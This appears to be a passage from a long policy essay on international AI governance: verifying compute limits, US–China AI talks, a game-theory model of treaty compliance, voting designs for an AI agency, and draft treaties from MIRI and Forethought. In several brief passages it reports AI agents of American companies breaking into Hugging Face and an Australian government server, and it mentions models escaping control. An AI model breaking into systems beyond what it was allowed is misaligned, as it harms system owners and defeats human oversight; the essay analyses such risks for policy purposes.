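A model can improve after inspectors have approved it. Its developer might train it further, connect it to better tools or let it use more computing time on each answer. None of the compute thresholds compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model, so a developer could stay below a threshold and still end up with a model that has an ability the threshold was meant to catch.

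Inspectors could count later training towards the original total and repeat their tests after every major change. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe would also cover models running on thousands of chips for months. Power sensors would probably miss small-scale use. This is a serious gap for some dangers, because a person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a few good answers and doesn't need a data centre to get them.

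### Military sites and trade secrets

A military data centre gives off as much heat as a commercial one of the same size, so satellites could find it. Getting inspectors inside would be much harder. Aarne and Petrie propose fitting government and military sites with sealed devices that confirm a single agreed fact, such as that no training run exceeded the limit. These devices would reveal nothing about sites where they were not installed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) expect severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile equipment such as weapons.

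Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which provides some precedent for openness about locations. Both sides could count missiles at those bases without learning how to build them. With AI, inspectors often want to examine the secret itself, since a rival that obtained a model's weights could use the model immediately.

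Several techniques would let inspectors check a fact without seeing the material behind it. In confidential computing, a protected part of a chip runs a test that both sides have approved and releases only the result. The British AI Security Institute has piloted this for safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But according to Ansari, the technique does not yet cover jobs that run on many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands.

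Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a chip, but they are slow. Anchuri and colleagues report that existing methods take hundreds of seconds per question for a model with a billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. A simpler approach is to have the training system sign a record of the data, settings and results as it works. The *AIBoMGen* (2026) prototype does this, but only for small models that work with tables and images.

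Trusted hardware is much faster than proofs, but as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes, its users have to trust the company that made it. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of confidential computing, so American inspectors would have to trust data from Huawei's chips and Chinese inspectors data from Nvidia's. Baker and colleagues recommend developing open designs that both sides could examine. Each side would still have to check that the factory had built the chips to that design.

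## Would the United States and China join, and who would enforce the rules?

Inspectors can count chips and install sensors only where a government lets them, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. By the end of 2026, neither country had agreed to outside inspection. Both had said AI should stay under human control and had begun to discuss how to warn each other of dangerous incidents.

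### The American position

The Trump administration opposes any international authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralize control of AI. He opposed a global regulator again at the Council a year later. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

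Trump is more open to arrangements that the United States leads or negotiates itself. In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, he offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system that every country could trust. The day after the Shenzhen summit, he told reporters that he and President Xi Jinping would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details or timetable. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China.

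At home, the administration relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord, in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An international agency could eventually use the work of such auditors. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, and other governments are not parties to it.

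### The Chinese position

China's government has said for years that it wants global rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI and said that every country has an equal right to develop the technology. It also opposed exclusive blocs and restrictions on supplies, an obvious reference to American chip controls. China has since founded its own organisation for AI cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

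China does not offer inspectors access to its laboratories or accept a limit on training in any of these statements. It therefore gives up little by supporting a world institution while the United States refuses one. Nobody will know how much inspection China would accept until somebody makes it a detailed offer.

Some prominent Chinese advisers oppose a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong soon after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published calls for caution on 30 November, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came before everything else and that he wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and mandatory incident reports but keeps developing. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar,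 OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that the experts were still open to working with the United States on safety. They were not speaking for the government, but their views would fit a regime of common standards much better than MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

The two governments held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and to create a separate channel for defusing serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)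 notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

Bessent added on 10 November that the dialogue would include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. The formal dialogue between their officials was separate, and United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. It is unclear whether the officials met that day.

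The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should never start a major military operation without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

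A channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents is a more realistic first step. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government must first require its own companies to report such incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff.

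Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow. He believes the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, wants the two governments to go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

### A small game

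Two governments may both prefer joint restraint to a race and still end up racing. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

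Now suppose that both sign a treaty, that inspectors detect a breach with probability p, and that a country caught racing alone loses F. Racing alone is then worth 4 − pF on average, and a government that expects the other to comply will hold back if

3 ≥ 4 − pF, which means pF ≥ 1.

If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 2. If they catch one in ten, it must be at least 10, which is more than three times the whole value of joint restraint. Better detection therefore allows milder penalties, which governments will find easier to agree on.

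The condition is stricter when a government doubts that the other side will comply. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that nobody punishes anyone if both race, since no one would be left to do it. Holding back is then worth 3q, and racing is worth (4 − pF)q + (1 − q). Holding back is the better choice if

q ≥ 1 ÷ pF.

If pF were exactly 1, a government would have to be certain that the other would comply, but it would only need to think compliance at least 50% likely if pF were 2.

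These results change if governments believe that racing alone is dangerous even for the winner. Suppose they value it at 2, because a model built in a hurry might escape control or be stolen. A government that trusts the other to hold back will then do the same even without a penalty for racing, since holding back together is worth 3. But if it expects the other to race, it will race too, because racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Each government will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so, and inspections would serve mainly to provide that reassurance, which they could do if they were regular.

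Much of the disagreement over a treaty is about which version is more accurate. MIRI's staff think the winner of a race would probably lose everything, so they would rate racing alone far below 3. A president who considers AI "almost completely good" will rate it higher. Governments could change their estimates after an accident or after tests that both sides accept, so an exchange of testing methods between Washington and Beijing might matter more than its modest description suggests.

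The game also doesn't account for a government that expects to win the race. If American officials value an open race at 3.5 because they think the United States would stay ahead, they will prefer it to joint restraint, which is worth 3. No penalty for cheating would persuade them to join, since a country that never signs the treaty can't break it. Other states would have to make joining more attractive or staying out less attractive.

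### What could other states do about a breach?

The United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions, including sanctions against themselves. The UN Charter makes a country abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions. The Council could still act against a smaller state. For example, if a company built a secret data centre in a country with weak laws, Washington and Beijing might both want to close it.

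Trade penalties don't need the Council's approval, but they are hard to use against the largest economies. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its own to 125 percent. About five weeks later they agreed to cut them because the tariffs were hurting both sides. China also supplies rare earths and other minerals that American factories need. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the present trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. A tariff over an AI breach could end it, and a government that expects its rival to preserve the truce will not take the threat of a tariff seriously.

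Denying a country chips is a more precise penalty because it directly limits what the country can train, but the United States already uses it against China. Chinese buyers need a licence to get Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including those on Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). These controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, and China cannot end them by accepting safety rules. To turn them into an incentive, Washington would have to offer to relax them if China complied and restore them if it cheated.

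Even that offer might not be worth much. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was developing its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Trump similarly said that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". The more chips China makes for itself, the less effect a later threat to cut off supplies will have.

Nobody can refuse chips to the United States in the same way, because American companies design most of them. The Netherlands could in theory stop ASML from selling the machines that chip factories need. But those machines contain American parts, and the factories also supply Europe, so a Dutch government would try this only if it were very alarmed.

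Penalties must also come in time, because a country in the game that gains a lasting advantage before anyone reacts may never face the penalty F. The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran wanted about a year to respond to a breach. Brundage points out that the equivalent period for AI might be months, but for some important changes it could conceivably be hours or even seconds.

Brundage supports an "IAEA for AI", but argues that the war over Iran shows inspection alone cannot prevent a crisis. Inspectors can establish facts, but they cannot decide what to do about a state that no longer wants to follow the rules, or about a danger that the rules leave out because negotiators had to satisfy everyone. He also thinks an agency could probably track the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the top thousand, and might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because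 it was slowing automated research.

He hopes that AI auditors might do some of this work, though he says nobody knows how well they would do it. Both governments would have to trust the auditing model, which an American or Chinese company would probably have built. A simpler precaution is to agree on the first steps in advance. For example, a treaty could require a suspicious training run to stop for two weeks while inspectors investigate. The pause would give governments time to talk before anyone considered an attack, though it would not settle a serious conflict.

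### Is American leadership safer than a treaty?

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should refuse any binding limits, though they support dialogue on safety. They think the country's lead in AI protects it and its allies, for example by strengthening cyber defences and making the armed forces more efficient. If the United States slows down, they expect China to catch up or overtake it, and then to spread technology and rules that suit an authoritarian government. Bessent argued similarly in November, calling an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

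Their first objection to treaties is that nobody agrees on what safe or fair AI means. Even people in the same country want different things from a model, and a world body that tried to settle this might restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. This is a good argument against a treaty on what AI may say, but a much weaker one against narrow rules. As Brundage observes, people generally do not want AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easier to build, and a government can test for such dangers without deciding what is fair.

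McBride and Thierer also doubt that anyone could verify a treaty. They say that nuclear weapons need rare and bulky materials, whereas the cost of training AI is falling, and that companies will not give inspectors the deep access to models and code they would need. They are right that companies guard their secrets and that falling costs weaken any fixed limit. But Brundage thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, and Belfield's count of manufacturers supports him. Inspectors could check the size of a training run without reading the developer's code, although monitoring chips would not reveal everything inside a model.

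McBride and Thierer's claim that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" is too strong. They can point to China's refusal to endorse even a non-binding text on military AI. But Russia cut its long-range nuclear forces to the limits of the 1991 START treaty by the 2001 deadline, while American inspectors visited its bases. The Soviet Union did break an earlier treaty on missile defence by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. So a rival may well cheat, as McBride and Thierer warn, and exposure can sometimes make it stop, but six years would be far too slow for AI.

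If China will race whatever the United States does, the United States does better to race too, and McBride and Thierer's conclusion follows. But a treaty could take effect only after both countries had let inspectors in, and could allow either to leave if the other cheated, so it need not bind one while the other continues. McBride and Thierer would reply that a country that cheated might gain months before anyone noticed. How serious that is depends on how well cheating can be detected and how quickly the other country could resume its own work.

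The harder problem for their argument is that a lead over China does not make American models safe. When they wrote in January 2025, they could cite research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. In 2026, American companies' agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government server. A larger lead would not have prevented either break-in, though it might have given the companies more time to be careful if they had chosen to use it that way. A national law could require such care, but an international agency becomes more useful when each country refuses to regulate because it fears that the other will not.

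### Could middle powers begin on their own?

If neither the United States nor China will join, other countries could try to influence the developers directly. In the commentary that PYMNTS summarises, LaForge and Orr want the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa to require testing before release and independent audits from any company that sells AI in their markets. They hope the group will agree on a common programme, including limits that no developer may cross, in time for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

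The named economies are a large market, together producing about $34 trillion a year by the IMF's estimates for 2025, somewhat more than the United States. A company would also save money if 32 countries accepted one set of tests instead of each running its own. The group does not need a Security Council vote or American consent, because every state can decide what companies may sell on its territory.

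The coalition can probably use market access to secure tests, audits and incident reports, but not to impose a pause. A developer with sales of $40 billion a year, a quarter of them in the coalition's countries, would almost certainly pay $500 million for testing and audits to keep those $10 billion in sales. But if the coalition told it to stop training its next model, the developer would also risk its $30 billion in sales elsewhere, and might prefer to leave the coalition's markets.

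The companies could also test the coalition's resolve by withholding their models from its members. McBride and Thierer report that EU rules have led many companies to withhold models from European consumers. Several products reached Europe later, so the withholding was often temporary. Still, hospitals and businesses that wait six months for a better model will complain to their governments, and each government will be tempted to grant an exception. India would be especially important because of its size, but it did not sign the September 2026 Call at the launch.

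Washington could also put pressure on the coalition. In June 2026 it showed that it could cut off foreign users within days. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought unfair to American companies. On 20 November 2026 he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, KJZZ reports. If he follows through, coalition members will host fewer of the computers they might want to inspect and will depend more on services that run in the United States.

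Chinese open-weight models would be difficult to control in this way. A coalition could bar cloud companies from offering an untested model and hospitals from using it, but it could not stop people from downloading it, and the developer might have few sales in the coalition's countries to lose. A rule that applied only to products on sale would also not cover models that a company never sells, such as the internal OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian portal.

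The coalition could partly close this second gap by applying its conditions to a company's entire operations. To sell anything in the group's markets, a developer would have to report serious incidents anywhere in the world, including those from internal experiments, and warn the country affected. This would burden developers far less than a pause, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a legal duty to report. It would also help countries outside the coalition. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, the Chinese government would be told even if it had never set up its own channel with the US government.

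## Who would control the agency, and what harm could it do?

A government deciding whether to join an AI agency will want to know who could outvote it. The UN General Assembly, the IMF and the IAEA have different voting systems, and a new agency could copy any of them.

### Three voting systems

The General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so small countries have as much say as large ones and nobody has to negotiate a voting formula. But most members have little AI to regulate. Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. The other 160 or so could reach the 129 votes needed for a two-thirds majority on their own. The agency's rules would fall mostly on the United States and China, which would have two votes between them, so neither is likely to let such an assembly stop a training run.

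Weighted votes, as in the IMF, would give the leading AI powers much more say. The difficulty is choosing the weights.

The IAEA's Board of Governors is a compromise between the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology and the wider membership. Each year the outgoing Board gives 13 of the 35 seats to the countries it considers most advanced, in the world or in their region. The agency's full membership elects the other 22. The regional rule guarantees seats for Africa and Latin America, and an AI board could include South Africa and Brazil in the same way. Politics still affects the choice of "most advanced" country. In 1977 the Board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt because of apartheid, although South Africa had the larger nuclear industry.

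No country has a veto on the IAEA's Board. Russia and China voted against reporting Iran in September 2026 and lost. The nuclear powers could accept having no veto partly because they decide which of their own plants inspectors may visit. An AI agency would mainly inspect American and Chinese companies, so both governments would risk much more by giving up a veto.

### If votes followed compute

Using figures from Epoch AI, Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5, which leaves roughly 5 percent for everyone else. Suppose each percent is worth one vote, and the EU and the remaining countries each vote as a bloc.

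If a decision needs 70 votes, the United States can pass it alone. If it needs 85, the United States can still do without China, because

75 + 5 + 5 = 85,

which is exactly enough.

The Banzhaf index measures how much power these votes would give each member to change a result. For each member, it counts the groups that could pass a decision with that member's votes but not without them. The member's voting power is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

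| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision | United States | China | EU | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | The United States alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | The United States and any one other | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 85 | The United States with China, or with both the EU and the others | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 86 to 90 | The United States and China together | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

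Raising the decision threshold by one vote, from 85 to 86, makes China as powerful as the United States and leaves everyone else with no influence. According to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, this lack of influence has occurred in practice with Luxembourg, which had a vote in the European Community's Council from 1958 to 1972 but could never affect the outcome.

China would have good reason to refuse the 85-vote rule, because its 15 votes would not be enough to block a decision. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that other states could combine against a major power that cannot block new rules. For example, they could restrict a type of chip used mainly in that country, or try to make it share its technology. The paper says a state is safe if its votes equal the total minus the number required, which here is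 15. But the other states would then hold exactly the 85 votes they need, so China would need one more vote to block them.

It might get that vote from a different set of data. Abecassis and colleagues also give the compute in large clusters as the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. If only these countries voted, China would have

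231,000 ÷ 1,389,000 ≈ 16.6 percent,

and therefore a veto. Governments would argue endlessly over such figures. Worse, a state could gain votes by building more data centres and would lose them by holding back, which is the wrong incentive for a safety agency.

At 70 votes, no other country would have much reason to join. At 86, the United States and China might both accept, but India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would have no power, and the agency could hardly claim to act for the world.

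It would help to require both a majority of the weighted votes and a majority of member states, as Rapkin and Strand proposed in work on the IMF that *Optimising the decision threshold* cites. If votes were weighted by compute, the United States would keep a veto, since all other countries together would hold only 25 percent of the votes, but it would also need the support of 97 of the 193 countries to pass a decision. China could still be outvoted, so it would probably demand its own veto on the most serious matters. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, has a similar rule for formal votes, though its members normally decide by consensus.

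Decisions about a single member's conduct could be made by "consensus minus one", so that the member cannot block them. An article in IPS Journal recommends the example of the OECD's convention against bribery, whose members approve reports on each country this way. In 2008 the OECD group publicly criticised Britain, which had dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems. Parliament passed a stricter bribery law two years later. Publishing a finding can therefore influence a government without a penalty, at least if that government cares about its reputation.

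### Two draft constitutions

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is designed first to get the United States and China to join. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. Other countries could join the council's debates by invitation and might later become members.

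The draft compares this council to the IAEA's Board, where no member has a veto. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to give written approval for every training run above 10²² FLOP, wherever it took place. A French university that wanted to use 16 H100 chips for two weeks would need permission from both countries' inspectors. The French government would have no vote on that decision, even though it had agreed to the treaty.

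Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a smaller group that would itself build AGI. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States would therefore need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision.

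There is a gap in this scheme. Companies may buy part of a 23 percent stake but get no votes for it. If they bought all of it, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the American share would be

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 percent,

which is more than two-thirds. Only the rule about founders would then restrain the United States on major decisions. The treaty could prevent this by fixing voting shares separately from investment.

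Forethought admits that the membership it proposes is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks this may be the only feasible form of international control. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes the choice more generally, as a club of like-minded states giving up wide membership to stay united. Neither draft gives a founding seat to Taiwan, which makes most AI chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out to make Chinese membership more likely.

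### Rules written by companies

Three of the four outside speakers at the Security Council's AI briefing in September 2026 came from companies. The IPS Journal article criticises the lack of women speakers, and of anyone from civil society or the Global South apart from member states' representatives. Companies that help write the rules can favour tests they already pass. But they also know their models best, and an agency that ignored them would probably write rules that do not work.

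Forethought proposes letting companies invest but not vote. That is a sensible minimum, but the project would also hire one or more of them to build its AI, and a contractor it could not replace would be hard to overrule. Companies can also influence the project through governments. At the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, only states vote, but some have put people from the shipping industry in their delegations.

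Giving other interests their own votes might be a better safeguard. In the International Labour Organization's annual conference, each country has two votes for its government, one for employers and one for workers. Since 1919, this has kept employers from writing labour standards alone. Employers and workers have national organisations that can choose delegates, but it is less obvious who would choose a delegate for people affected by AI.

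### States that may build and states that may not

Forethought's plan would divide states much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Nobody could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission, and countries that tried would lose all AI-related trade. MIRI's ban is fairer in this respect because it also applies to the United States and China. Forethought's supporters could reply that one project is easier to control than a race between several, and that a small share in it is better than none.

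They could also set a time limit. Forethought's treaty would be provisional, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964 under an interim agreement. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes, but the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, limited any member to 40 percent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than others, such as CERN.

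The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a 25-year time limit, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, even though the five nuclear powers had not disarmed. Intelsat's smaller members had more to bargain with, because they were customers and some could build their own satellites. Five years after AGI, the states that control it might no longer need anything from the others. An earlier date would be safer, and the treaty should make the old voting shares expire if the talks fail.

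Poorer countries also object to how little say they have. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that they often bear heavy compliance burdens with hardly any influence on decisions, while some major countries dominate the agenda or leave. In September 2026 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged countries of the Global South to make sure that their concerns "do not get deprioritised" (Outlook India, *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*). Good safety rules would protect these countries too, for example from an AI-made epidemic, but their governments would have more reason to enforce rules they had helped to write.

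Separate chambers have worked for this purpose. The fund that helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer has a committee of seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in each group. The fund has operated since 1991, and countries have stopped using almost all of the chemicals originally targeted. But the committee mostly approves grants, which are easier to agree on than halting an American training run.

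A seat is also of little use to a country with no one qualified to fill it. The IPS Journal article points out that the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on standards, works because its members have similar jobs at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies.

### Spying and military secrets

Inspectors who can read a developer's code might pass it to their own government. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Governments had lent the UN most of those inspectors. The body that replaced the inspectorate hired its own staff, a safeguard an AI agency could copy.

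MIRI's draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site. But it also requires states to hand over copies of a model on request, including the finished version, and the technical body to share information about declared runs with the US and China. A country whose company had found a better training method would have good reason to object. Checks that reveal only whether a developer has kept to the limit would be much safer, once they work on large clusters.

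The chemical weapons inspectorate offers some reassurance that inspectors can protect companies' secrets. It has carried out thousands of inspections at commercial plants since 1997 under detailed confidentiality rules, and companies still let its inspectors in. However, a chemical process is less tempting to steal than model weights, because a thief would still have to build a plant to use it.

Governments will want to exempt their armed forces altogether. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, advises the UN to concentrate on civilian AI because the major powers disagree so much about weapons. He points to a 2023 resolution that merely stressed the need to address autonomous weapons. India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

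An exemption may be necessary to get these countries to join, but it would leave defence ministries the same loophole as the certification scheme does. A treaty could limit the damage by making each state declare how much compute it was withdrawing for military use, so that inspectors could check the rest. IAEA agreements already contain a similar arrangement for nuclear fuel in submarines, but no country has used it yet, so there is no evidence that it works.

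### Restrictions on research

Under MIRI's draft, developers could use only approved methods in training runs above 10²² FLOP. This might delay a better way to train a medical model, or a method that made models safer. MIRI dislikes restricting research, but cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Another such invention could make a compute limit ineffective with almost no warning.

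As a safeguard, the head of the technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, unless the United States or China objected. Researchers would also need a way to appeal to someone independent of both countries.

Even a body as powerful as the UN Security Council can accept an outside check. An ombudsperson reviews requests from people who want to be removed from the Council's al-Qaeda sanctions list. A recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or the Council itself decides otherwise. Dozens of people have been removed this way. Judging whether a new training method is dangerous would be harder than reviewing a sanctions case, because the reviewers would need to understand the method as well as its inventor does.

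### Too much power in one body

MIRI's authors accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence if there is no treaty. But this assumes that someone could make a superintelligence obey, which they think developers are not on course to achieve. Their separate argument about extinction does not answer the worry about authoritarian rule. Readers who expect neither extinction nor control by a few people soon will mainly see new surveillance powers.

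The draft does limit those powers. The head of the technical body could change the rules immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council could also dismiss the head, though that power could be abused. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, and the members voted him out. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. A fixed term, with dismissal only for proven misconduct, would better protect the head of the technical body.

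Forethought's project would have far more power than an inspectorate, because it would own the most capable AI in the world. Each founder would hold part of an encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. Any founder's leaders could also shut down the data centres. No existing institution has tested such a system. A single hostile or careless government could use the shutdown switches to stop the whole project. The United States, which would host half of the data centres, might disable the switches before its partners could react.

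Nabil would limit the danger by giving any new body a narrow mandate. This helps, but mandates tend to grow. The IMF, for example, took on crisis lending to poorer countries after the exchange-rate system it had supervised collapsed. The IAEA's separation of inspection from punishment has lasted longer. The agency leaves binding sanctions to the Security Council, which limits the harm a biased inspector can do, but the Council may then do nothing, as in Syria's case.

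## Would another design work better or be ready sooner?

An agency with fair voting rules could still be the wrong kind of body for AI. Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Other international bodies oversee air safety and anti-money-laundering efforts without inspecting companies, and governments set up some of them within months.

### Objections to the nuclear model

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq as the exception, but doubt that the same method would work for AI. A nuclear bomb needs special materials that leave measurable traces, and a country that cannot get them cannot build one. AI, by contrast, is software with countless uses. People everywhere already use it, and open-source models make it even harder to contain.

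These objections are stronger for finished models than for training. Afina and Lewis accept that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers. Inspectors could count the chips used for it. Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but they do not show that AI threatens humanity.

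Stewart's political objection, in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), is that states must agree on what a threat is, and that it is credible, before they will act on it together. They had not agreed on AI by July 2026, when the UN held its first dialogue on the subject in Geneva. Komaitis (2026) reports in *The Internet Had a North Star* that speakers all praised safety and accountability but disagreed on what governing AI should achieve.

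But states may not need to agree on everything. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays by outside experts, Julia Morse points out that countries have negotiated 13 agreements against particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on a definition of terrorism. They have spent more than 20 years negotiating a comprehensive convention without concluding one. Governments could similarly ban the use of AI to design biological weapons while still arguing about superintelligence. Stewart's objection is therefore weaker against an agency with a narrow task.

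Only some of these points count against Bretton Woods. Money was also in wide use in 1944 and could buy almost anything, but the IMF supervised exchange rates, which governments controlled, rather than what people did with their money. Private ownership and the lack of agreement are bigger difficulties. No finance ministry controls a frontier model. Most of the delegates in 1944 had lived through the Depression and wanted to stop competitive devaluation, whereas governments today have no comparable shared experience of an AI disaster.

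### Civil aviation: common standards and audits of states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets safety standards for international flights. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a similar regime, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*.

ICAO's founders succeeded partly by leaving out what they could not agree on. At the Chicago conference of 1944, Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, and the United States wanted open competition. *Look to the Skies*, an essay by Pablo Angulo Troconis and Claire Melamed on the policy site [Re]Group, describes the dispute. The delegates never settled it, and countries still trade landing rights in separate deals. But the conference's subcommittees did agree on weather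 reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain in the Microsoft collection how a standard becomes a rule.

1. A panel of technical experts drafts it, and a commission of 19 specialists reviews it.
2. ICAO's Council, which has 36 member states, adopts it by a two-thirds vote.
3. It takes effect four months later unless a majority of all 193 members object. A state that cannot or will not comply may register a difference.
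4. Each state writes the standard into its own law and supervises its own airlines.
5. ICAO audits the state's laws and regulators, but never an airline, and publishes any serious safety concerns.

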